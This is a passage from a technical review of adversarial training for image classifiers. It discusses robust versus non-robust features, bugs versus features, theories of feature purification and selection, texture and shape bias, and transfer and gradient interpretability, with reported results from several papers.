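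If deep networks also give up useful features, their clean accuracy should fall as training uses larger perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues found this drop on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with adversarial training against perturbations of up to 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels. Including clean images in every batch raised clean accuracy at 8 levels to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

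With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. It reduced clean accuracy only when there were enough images for ordinary training to work well, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. This fits the weak-feature model, in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness remains even with unlimited data.

The conflict is avoidable on some data sets. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional problem that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Ordinary training still finds a fragile classifier because it uses a second, non-robust feature that the network could drop without losing accuracy.

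Attacks with very large budgets can show which features remain after adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 budget of 4.7, about 15 times the budget used in adversarial training. The resulting images looked like noisy versions of the originals when the network was ordinary, but often looked like members of another class when it was adversarially trained. To change a robust network's prediction, the attack had to change features that people also use to recognise the object.

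### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

Pictures like these are suggestive, but they don't show that the features account for the robustness. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by trying to pass a robust network's features to a new network through the training images alone. On CIFAR-10 they did the following:

1. Train a network adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
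3. Adjust the second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's final representation of it is close to that of $x$.
4. Store the adjusted image with the label of $x$.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The random starting image matters because it still contains patterns that the robust network doesn't respond to. Those patterns are unrelated to the new label, so learning them doesn't help the new network predict it. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

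| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third network was trained without adversarial examples, yet it was fairly robust to small perturbations. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered its robust accuracy by at most two more points. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture, so the images weren't just a way of copying the old network's weights.

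Images rebuilt from the robust network were better than the control, which would not be expected if adversarial training had only hidden the gradients and left the features alone. At least part of the change is therefore in what the final representation responds to.

The new network recovered only part of the adversarially trained network's robustness. At a budget of 0.5, it had less than a third of that network's robust accuracy. Some of the shortfall comes from the method, because some robustness was lost on new rebuilt images and more was lost on real ones. At a budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt images it trained on, 62% on new rebuilt images and 48% on real test images.

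### Training on the attack's target labels

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues reverses the approach and keeps only what an attack adds to an image. They perturbed each training image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong label. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images with those wrong labels and tested it on clean, correctly labelled photographs.

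The wrong labels came in two versions. In one, each label was random. In the other, it was always the next class in a fixed order, so every image that a person would see as a cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned the visible patterns from the second set would call test cats deer and score almost zero on the true labels.

The network trained on random labels reached 63.3% on the test set, and the one trained on next-class labels reached 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. These results are the main evidence that ordinary networks use non-robust features and that standard attacks exploit them.

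Ilyas and colleagues also built the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, and this version of the experiment, reported in an appendix, is more informative about adversarial training.

| Network attacked to make the training set | Random labels, tested on true labels | Next-class labels, tested on true labels | Next-class labels, tested on next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
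| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the robust network, the new network learned the visible patterns and classified cats as deer. The perturbations contained hardly any useful information to counteract those patterns. An L2 change of 0.5 can't move the adversarially trained network's output far towards another class, whatever features that network responds to.

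That conclusion has limits. Most attacks on the robust network fail at this budget, so the network never assigned the target label to many of the stored images. To that extent, the experiment only measures the network's robustness again. A network with masked gradients would also have produced useless perturbations, so the conclusion also depends on separate evidence that multi-step adversarial training doesn't mask gradients. The result also doesn't show whether the network has dropped its non-robust features or only relies on them less, as happens in the model with normal distributions.

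### Leaks and bugs

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined a weakness in the random-label version. Suppose a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves the feature slightly towards the image's assigned label, so the new training set contains a faint but reliable trace of it. Goh calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. This leakage probably also explains the 25.2% in the table above, which is well above chance even though the attacked network was robust.

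In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had designed the next-class version partly to rule this out. In that version, the attack can only move the feature of a cat labelled "dog" from 1 to 0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong label. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy on the true labels, even though any robust feature it learned should have lowered that accuracy.

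A different objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He argued that some adversarial examples involve no useful feature of the data and are just defects in one particular classifier. To find them, he trained ten more networks $f_i$ from fresh starting weights and looked for perturbations that fool the target network $f$ but not the other ten. With $y$ the true label and $t$ the target label, the attack minimises

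$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD. But its examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with these examples, the new network learned nothing about real photographs and scored 2.5% on the true labels.

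Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile features. Its images are black or white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its prediction on almost any test image. The network had been robust after one epoch, before it fitted the wrong labels. On this data set, the network could therefore become robust by fitting fewer wrong labels, without giving up any feature.

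Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had claimed that useful non-robust features exist, so removing bugs won't be enough to make networks robust, but had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples fit their finding that the architectures that learned most from their relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks transferred from the original network. A new network should therefore learn very little from examples that don't transfer.

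Which features a network prefers seems to depend on the attack, the budget and the architecture, which weakens one of their arguments. They took the comparison of 43.7% with 16.2% to mean that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. The order reversed when Nakkiran ran the ordinary PGD version with an L∞ budget of 8 levels, and the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the next-class ones.

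Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define another that agrees with it on every image in the data distribution and behaves differently just off it. This second feature is useful and non-robust, so every data set has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits artificial cases, such as a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. They reply that the experiments rule out this case, because an attack would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the attacked images would fail on real ones. The evidence for useful non-robust features therefore rests more on the next-class experiment than on the definition.

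### Does adversarial training remove the features or the bugs?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tried to measure how much features and bugs each contribute to a network's weakness, before and after adversarial training. It assumes that networks trained the same way from different starting weights learn much the same features but have different bugs. For each adversarial example, it measures how much the perturbation changes the average output of four such networks, then divides that change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved to get a score. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed features the networks share, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

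For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1 brightness level, but only 0.2% did at 8 levels. Attacks with small budgets mostly exploited bugs, and those with larger budgets exploited features. For an adversarially trained network, the share below 0.1 was 42.8% at 5 levels, 36.6% at 8 and 3.5% at 32. Attacks on this network also shifted from bugs to features, but at much larger budgets.

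The same paper measured the smallest perturbation that changes the shared features enough to alter the prediction. On CIFAR-10, this averaged about 3 brightness levels for ordinary networks and 13 for adversarially trained ones. On SVHN, it rose from about 5 to 11. The features that adversarially trained networks share are therefore harder to manipulate, which Nakkiran's bugs alone would not explain.

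Sharpness-aware minimization perturbs the network's weights during training, instead of its inputs, so that the loss changes less when the weights change. At a budget of 1 level, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at about 3 levels. The method removed bugs without making the features less fragile, whereas adversarial training did both.

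These results depend on the assumption about shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* acknowledges that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that the assumption may fail when networks vary a lot between training runs. A bug that the architecture produces in every run would count as a feature.

### Why rebuilt images fall short

The same paper repeated the experiment with rebuilt images, using L∞ attacks. At 3 brightness levels, ordinary training on images rebuilt from a robust network gave 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8 levels, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. (The attack had to reach one chosen wrong class, so all of these are higher than they would be under an attack that accepts any error.)

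Li and colleagues had seen a similar gap in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they took it as a sign that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust. If that is right, adversarial training must do more than select features, and protection against bugs is an obvious candidate.

The later paper tested that explanation and found evidence against it. Only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained on rebuilt images scored below 0.1 at 8 levels, so most of them were changing shared features, which means the non-robust features had come back. The researchers also rebuilt the images again from the new network. The results looked like those made from an ordinary network, although the researchers judged this only by eye.

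Their explanation is that robust features partly consist of non-robust ones. They cite earlier work, including *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, which found the two kinds entangled. A wheel, for example, is also a collection of edges and fine textures. An image rebuilt to contain a wheel also contains those, and ordinary training can use them without detecting the whole wheel. A training set can limit which patterns are available, but it can't determine how a network computes its answer from them. Adversarial training influences that computation at every training step, which would explain why its effect is so hard to reproduce with a set of images.

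### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) argues that whether adversarial training keeps a feature depends on how many classes share it, as well as on how robust it is. It also argues that the network drops some useful robust features late in training.

Wei and colleagues wanted to explain robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. During multi-step adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and doesn't require a weak training attack. In the main run by Wei and colleagues, which trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. The effect is stronger at a perturbation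 budget of 8 levels than at 2.

A cross-class feature is one that several classes have in common, such as wheels, which appear on both cars and trucks. To measure how much a network uses such features, Wei and colleagues looked at the last layer, where the score for class $i$ is a sum over the units of the final representation $g(x)$:

$$z_i(x) = \sum_j g(x)_j\, W_{ij}$$

The terms of this sum form a vector of each unit's contribution to the score. They averaged this vector over the adversarial test images of each class and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. A high similarity between cars and trucks means the network uses many of the same units to recognise both. Adding up the positive similarities gives one number for the whole network.

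The overlap between classes was visible at epoch 70, larger at epoch 108, and much smaller by the end of training. Wei and colleagues report that the most robust network had more overlap than the overfitted one across several data sets, architectures and types of budget.

Their explanation is that shared features help at first but later get in the way of lowering the training loss. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that for a picture of a car, wheels add 2 to the scores for "car" and "truck", a car-shaped roof adds another 2 to "car", and the other eight classes score 0. The probability of "car" is then 78%, and the loss is 0.25. If the network ignores the wheels and doubles the weight on the roof, "car" scores 4 and everything else scores 0. The probability rises to 86%, and the loss falls to 0.15. But if a perturbation hides the roof, the second network scores every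 class 0, while the first still scores "car" and "truck" above the other classes.

Wei and colleagues give examples in which the network seems to drop features as training continues. They chose test images that the network classified correctly under attack when its accuracy under attack peaked, but not at the end of training, and mapped the regions that contributed most to the correct class. For one car, the map at the peak covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels, while the later map covered only the roof. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

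The account could also explain why softer training labels reduce robust overfitting. In knowledge distillation, the network learns partly from the output probabilities of another trained network, which may give "truck" some probability for a picture of a car. A feature shared by cars and trucks then raises the loss less. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 with this method. In their own run, the overlap between classes hardly fell after the peak.

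This evidence doesn't establish that losing shared features causes the decline. Wei and colleagues accept that the network also memorises the training images and their perturbed copies late in training. Memorising could both push the classes' representations apart and lower test robustness, without the first causing the second. Distillation doesn't rule this out, because labels that give some probability to similar classes encourage overlap directly, whether or not the overlap protects the network. A stronger test would preserve the shared features while the network kept memorising with ordinary labels, and check whether robust accuracy still fell.

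## How the weight updates could produce robust features

Several theories describe how the weights change from one update to the next, whereas experiments on input features compare finished networks. The theories use artificial data simple enough that all of training can be analyzed mathematically. They differ on what adversarial training does. According to one, ordinary training finds the right features but contaminates them, and adversarial training removes the contamination. According to another, ordinary training learns the wrong features, and adversarial training learns different ones.

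### Purification: the same features, cleaned

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, used a sparse coding model, in which each input is a sum of a few features drawn from a large stock:

$$x = Mz + \xi, \qquad y = \operatorname{sgn}(w^\star \cdot z)$$

The columns $M_1, M_2, \dots$ of $M$ are the features, all perpendicular and of length 1. The list $z$ gives the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros, $\xi$ is noise, and every feature has some influence on the label $y$. After ordinary training, a typical neuron's weights have the form

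$$w_j \approx M_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \beta_i M_i$$

with every $\beta_i$ very small. The neuron has one main direction and a faint trace of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

To see roughly where the mixture comes from and why it matters, suppose there are a million features. Each input contains 400 of them, each with strength $+0.05$ or $-0.05$, so the input has length 1. The label is the sign of the sum of these strengths. The network has one neuron per feature. Each neuron passes on the value it receives if the absolute value exceeds 0.02 and outputs zero otherwise, and the network adds up the outputs. The total typically has an absolute value of about 1.

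Each training update adds a small multiple of $yx$ to the weights of every active neuron. A neuron is active when its own feature is present, and then $yx$ averages 0.002 along that feature. But the label also depends slightly on all the other features, so $yx$ averages 0.0000008 along each of them. The neuron's weights therefore end up with 0.0004 units of every other feature for each unit of its own.

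On a normal input, the mixture adds only about 0.0004 to a neuron's input of 0.05. An attacker can shift all million features by 0.00001 against the label, a perturbation of length 0.01. Through the mixture, these shifts sum to 0.004 in each active neuron. Across 400 active neurons, the total moves by 1.6, enough to flip most predictions. Without the mixtures, the same attack would move the total by 0.004, and the best attack of that length, which concentrates on the 400 features present, would move it by 0.2.

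Adversarial training removes the mixtures because the attack points mostly along them. The attack follows the input gradient, which is proportional to the sum of the active neurons' weights. In that sum, the 400 main directions are perpendicular and add up to a length of only 20, while the mixtures are nearly parallel and add up to 160. When the network trains on $x + \delta$, the perturbation subtracts almost 0.01 from an active neuron's weights along the mixture, where the clean input adds only 0.0008. Along the main direction, it subtracts less than 0.0001, while the clean input adds 0.002. Once the mixtures have shrunk, the attack points along the main directions instead, but it subtracts only 0.0005, which is less than the clean input adds, so the main directions remain.

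Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a two-layer network that starts from random weights. Ordinary training gives high clean accuracy but leaves the network vulnerable to small perturbations of a certain length. Adversarial training with a one-step L2 attack makes the same kind of network robust to every perturbation of that length, including ones the training attack would never produce.

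They also proved that simpler models, such as linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials, cannot resist perturbations of this length however they are trained. In the example, a linear model would fail because it has no thresholds, so all million neurons would respond to the attack and the total would move by 10.

To look for purification in real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights at random initialisation, after ordinary training, and after adversarial training that started from the ordinarily trained weights. If purification occurs, the cosine similarity should be low between the first two (they suggest 0.2 as an example) and high between the last two (such as 0.8). They present CIFAR-10 experiments in support of this. In the calculation above, removing the whole mixture leaves a cosine similarity of 0.93 between the old and new weights, although it completely changes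 the effect of the attack.

However, the design of the weight comparison favours purification. A network that starts adversarial training from trained weights may stay near them simply because it started there. Starting from random weights would avoid this, but then neuron 12 in one network might not correspond to neuron 12 in the other.

### Selection: different features

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) model non-robust features as part of the data. Each input consists of patches, like the small squares of an image. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a faint texture. The attacker can replace a weak feature with one from another class, but cannot erase a strong feature.

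In their simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen have a non-robust feature of strength 1. Let $A$ be a neuron's weight on the robust feature and $B$ its weight on the non-robust one. The neurons respond to weak inputs in proportion to the cube of the input, so early in ordinary training the weights grow roughly as

$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^2 \cdot 2^3, \qquad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^2 \cdot 15 \cdot 1^3$$

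where $c$ is a small constant. The factors are 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature grows faster, and because each weight feeds its own growth, the gap widens quickly. If both start equal, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ takes off. The network then classifies the training data correctly, the loss gradient fades, and the robust feature stops growing before the network has really learned it.

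The outcome depends on these proportions. With seven weak patches instead of fifteen, the factors would be 8 and 7, and ordinary training would favour the robust feature. Li and Li assume that the weak features have the larger factor, which is plausible for photographs but hard to check.

Adversarial training starts in much the same way. Li and Li analysed an attack that takes one step proportional to the input gradient, up to the budget. A new network's weights are so small that this step hardly changes the input. As the network comes to rely on the weak features, the attack on them grows until it cancels them, which is possible because the budget (1.2) exceeds their strength (1). They then contribute nothing to the updates, and $B$ stops growing. The robust feature keeps at least 0.8 of its strength under attack, so $A$ continues to grow and eventually overtakes $B$. In the simulation,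 this happened at around epoch 150, and until then the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

Li and Li proved that ordinary training produces a fragile network and adversarial training produces a robust one, both with nearly perfect accuracy on clean data. In their argument, the adversarially trained network keeps the non-robust feature, but that feature's weight stops growing and the robust feature outweighs it.

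The early phase may result from the attack Li and Li chose. L∞ attacks such as FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so their perturbations are full size from the first update, however weakly the network responds. Li and Li list the one-step attack and the two-layer network as limitations of the proof.

They also looked for the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their measure, feature learning accuracy, is a network's accuracy on inputs that contain only one kind of feature. For photographs, they used images rebuilt from an ordinary network and from an adversarially trained one, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. During ordinary training, networks mainly learned to classify the images rebuilt from the ordinary network. Adversarial training limited this learning and raised accuracy on the images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network. The result fits the theory,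 but the test is partly circular because the examples of robust features came from an adversarially trained network.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of theory to networks that learn from the outputs of a robust teacher, and argues that a highly robust teacher can fail to help because its outputs disturb the student's feature learning. It also cites an analysis by Li and Li that traces the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data to memorisation, which Wei and colleagues had also seen late in adversarial training.

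### When the network chases the attack

Both proofs conclude that adversarial training finds a robust network. However, *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that adversarial training can fail even for a linear classifier. The paper treats training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns, each making the best possible reply to the other's last move.

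Suppose a non-robust feature has an average value of $0.01y$ and the attacker has a budget of 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts its average to $-0.01y$. The feature now reliably indicates the wrong label, so a classifier refitted to the attacked data gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the average to $0.03y$, and the next classifier gives the feature a positive weight again. The sign can keep flipping forever. Balcan and colleagues proved that if there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the weights never converge.

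A test of this idea used 2,000 such features and one robust feature that matches the label 70% of the time. Alternating training gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

The game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its move alone. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature just enough to bring its average to zero, instead of pushing it as far as the budget allows. The feature then carries no information about the label, so the classifier gives it no weight. The attacker therefore gains nothing by shifting it differently. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has this same classifier.

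One can also avoid the flipping directly by minimising the worst-case loss with the handicap $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ written into it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this removes the weak features for normal distributions, and Balcan and colleagues extended the proof to any independent features whose averages are opposite in the two classes. In the test with 2,000 features, this method gave 70% clean and 70% robust accuracy, as expected from a classifier that uses only the robust feature.

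How much this threatens ordinary practice depends on how far the classifier moves between attacks. On a task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, Balcan and colleagues found that alternating training was about as robust as the direct method when the classifier took one gradient step per attack. With two steps its robust accuracy fell by 10 points, and with three by almost 20. They called the agreement at one step surprising, but it follows from the formulas. With the perturbation held fixed at $\delta = -y\varepsilon\operatorname{sgn}(w)$, the derivative of $-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)$ with respect to the weights is

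$$-yx + \varepsilon\operatorname{sgn}(w)$$

which is also the derivative of $-y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The first step after each attack is therefore the same in both methods, and only later steps, taken against an outdated attack, can differ. The multi-step method of Mądry and colleagues computes a new attack for every weight update, so the flipping is mainly a warning about training schemes that attack less often.

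### Telling purification from replacement

The two positive theories are more compatible than they seem, because purification is consistent with the evidence that attacks exploit useful patterns in the data. In the sparse coding model, every individual feature is robust. In the example with a million features, their sum predicts the label perfectly, but a perturbation of length 0.01 can shift it by 10. This sum is a useful non-robust input feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Because it is a property of the data and not of one set of weights, perturbations along it should fool other networks too.

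The accounts differ mainly on what an ordinary network already contains. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, it has the robust features, and adversarial training only has to remove the mixtures. In Li and Li's model, it has barely learned the robust features, so removing mixtures from its weights would not help. Elimadi's view is closer to Li and Li's, since he holds that adversarial training drops the fragile features.

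Similar weights before and after adversarial training don't show that a deep network still relies on the same features. Training could leave the neurons already in use unchanged and form the robust features in idle ones, in which case most weights would look unchanged.

A better test would edit the ordinary network itself. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of it on adversarial examples, find the few directions along which the weights of most neurons in a layer shrank, and then remove only those directions from the original weights, without further training. If adversarial training purifies features, the edited network should gain much of the robustness and keep most of its clean accuracy. If adversarial training replaces features, the edit should destroy clean accuracy, because the original network has little else to rely on. Researchers would have to run the test separately on each layer,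 since training could purify early features and replace later ones.

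## How internal representations differ, and at which layers

Researchers can also compare networks through their activations. Most of these studies examine what information about an image the final representation contains. Others compare networks layer by layer to find which layers adversarial training changes.

### Rebuilding an image from its representation

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested whether two images with the same representation also look alike. Just as Ilyas and colleagues did to rebuild their training images, they changed a source image $x_1$ by gradient descent until its final representation $R$ was close to that of a target image $x_2$:

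$$\min_\delta \; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

This is called inversion. The networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, either normally or adversarially with an L2 budget.

The result looked like the target with a robust network, whatever the source, but often still looked like the source with an ordinary network, even though its representation almost matched the target's.

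Adversarial training changed how Engstrom and colleagues' robust network represents images well outside the region that the training attack explored. To check whether inversion showed more than the stability that training requires within its small budget, they limited the length of $\delta$ and measured how close the two representations could get. A small change was enough to bring them close in the ordinary network, but in the robust network they stayed far apart until the limit was much larger than the training budget.

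Inversion also worked for images from classes that the network had never seen, and even for random patterns. In another test, Engstrom and colleagues changed an image to maximise the activation of a single unit. In robust networks, this produced recognisable objects or parts of objects, and the same unit produced the same kind of picture from different starting images. In ordinary networks, the results were mostly meaningless to people.

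Apart from the distance measurement, this evidence is pictures judged by eye. The representation also can't be strictly invertible. A ResNet-50 reduces an image of 150,528 numbers to a representation of 2,048, so many different images must share each representation. The experiment shows which of these images gradient descent finds, and a different search might find one that doesn't look like the target.

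### From texture to shape

Inverted images suggest that robust networks record more of what people see, but the images don't show which visual properties matter most. One proposal is that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from texture to shape. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed that ordinary networks rely heavily on texture. When they gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

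Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this proposal by damaging either the texture or the shape in test images. They compared nine adversarially trained ResNet-18s with an ordinary one on each data set. They also trained an ordinary network for less time, so that its clean accuracy was about as low as the robust networks'. Without this control, any difference between ordinary and robust networks might only have reflected the latter's lower accuracy.

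They used three main kinds of damage. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a random painting, which changes its textures but keeps its outlines. Saturation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, so that at the highest level a mid-grey of 0.55 becomes 0.998. Shuffling cuts the image into squares and rearranges them, which breaks up shapes but keeps most of the texture. The table gives results for Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. Each figure is the percentage of images classified correctly before the damage that the network still classified correctly afterwards.

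| Damage to the image | Ordinary | Ordinary, short training | PGD-trained, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | 16.83% | 9.75% | 19.75% |
| Highest saturation | 20.03% | 23.08% | 51.91% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 squares | 84.76% | 75.59% | 58.13% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 squares | 51.50% | 33.41% | 20.14% |

The robust network does better when the texture is damaged and worse when the shape is damaged. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced 200-class version of ImageNet, the gain under style transfer was larger, from 7.25% to 18.81%.

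The shift towards shape doesn't explain the robustness, though. On Caltech-256, the network trained at 1 brightness level did better under style transfer (22.07%) than the one trained at 8 levels, yet its accuracy against PGD at 8 levels was 1.70%, compared with 31.16% for the other network. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained with FGSM at 8 levels had 0.01% robust accuracy, which looks like catastrophic overfitting, but it still scored 15.07% under style transfer, about twice the ordinary network's score. Other kinds of training can also produce the shift. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training on images with added noise, blur and colour distortion substantially reduces texture bias.

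"Shape" may also be too specific a description. Zhang and Zhu filtered the Caltech-256 images by spatial frequency, which separates gradual changes in brightness from fine detail. With only the low frequencies left, a PGD-trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers and an ordinary network kept 15.8%. With only the high frequencies left, the PGD-trained network kept 3.6% and the ordinary network kept 16.5%. The PGD-trained network may simply be insensitive to faint, fine detail, and so rely on the outlines that remain without it. Training against small changes to individual pixels would be expected to have this effect.

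The type of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu trained a network against slightly warped images, and it was about as vulnerable to PGD as an ordinary network. Maps of the pixels that most affected its output were quite different from those of PGD-trained networks.

### Transfer to new tasks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust networks' representations are more useful for other tasks than those of standard networks, which suggests that robust networks don't only lose information. They reused networks trained on ImageNet for twelve other classification tasks in two ways. In the first, they froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on its final representation. In the second, they retrained the whole network on the new task, starting from the ImageNet weights. The table shows five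 of the twelve tasks.

| New task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

The frozen robust networks scored higher on all twelve tasks, although three of the differences were under a quarter of a point. Yet they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. For one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy, measured after full retraining, from 96.08% to 97.27%. Among networks trained with the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better. Salman and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy each help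 transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness at the expense of accuracy.

The best amount of robustness depended on the task. When Salman and colleagues tuned the L2 perturbation budget used in training separately for each task, the best value was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. They suspected that image resolution was responsible, because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and have to be enlarged for an ImageNet network. When they shrank the images of all twelve tasks to that size and enlarged them again, larger budgets worked better on the other tasks too.

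The two largest gains in the table therefore come from blurry images. Zhang and Zhu's frequency test suggests this is because ordinary networks do badly without fine detail, while robust networks don't need it. But this can't explain the smaller gains on sharp photographs. Reduced reliance on texture can't explain them alone either, because networks trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every task that Salman and colleagues compared. They consider the reason for the improvement an open problem.

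### What a readable gradient shows

Input gradients are another common source of evidence about representations. When plotted as an image, an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient often traces the object. Several studies cited this as a sign that robust networks had learned more meaningful features.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, warned that a gradient can look meaningful to a person without accurately describing the network's representation. They cited deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two older methods for showing which pixels matter to a network. Both produce sharp pictures, but later work showed that they partly reconstruct the input image and have little to do with the network's decision.

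They then tested whether robust networks' gradients can be used to identify informative pixels. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by the gradient, replaced the top-ranked ones with a constant, and trained a new network on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the new network should lose a lot of accuracy. In a second test, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, which should reduce accuracy only slightly. In both tests, gradients from networks trained against stronger attacks generally gave better rankings. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained against L2 attacks, in the second test.

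Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes the gradient reflect the representation better. Their test is indirect because it trains a new network each time. It shows that the top-ranked pixels carry information about the label, but the original network could be using different information.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain readable gradients without referring to what the network represents. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, often called the data manifold. Small changes along the manifold turn one plausible image into another, while most other changes only add noise. The gradient therefore has two parts:

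$$\nabla_x L = g_{\text{on}} + g_{\text{off}}$$

If a network is much less sensitive to changes off the manifold, $g_{\text{off}}$ is small, and what remains looks like a natural change to the image.

Suppose that a CIFAR-10 image can change naturally in 30 of its 3,072 dimensions. If the loss is equally steep in every dimension, the off-manifold part of the gradient, $g_{\text{off}}$, is over 99% as long as the whole gradient, so the gradient looks like noise. For the on-manifold and off-manifold parts to be equally long, the slope has to be about ten times smaller in each off-manifold dimension than in each on-manifold one.

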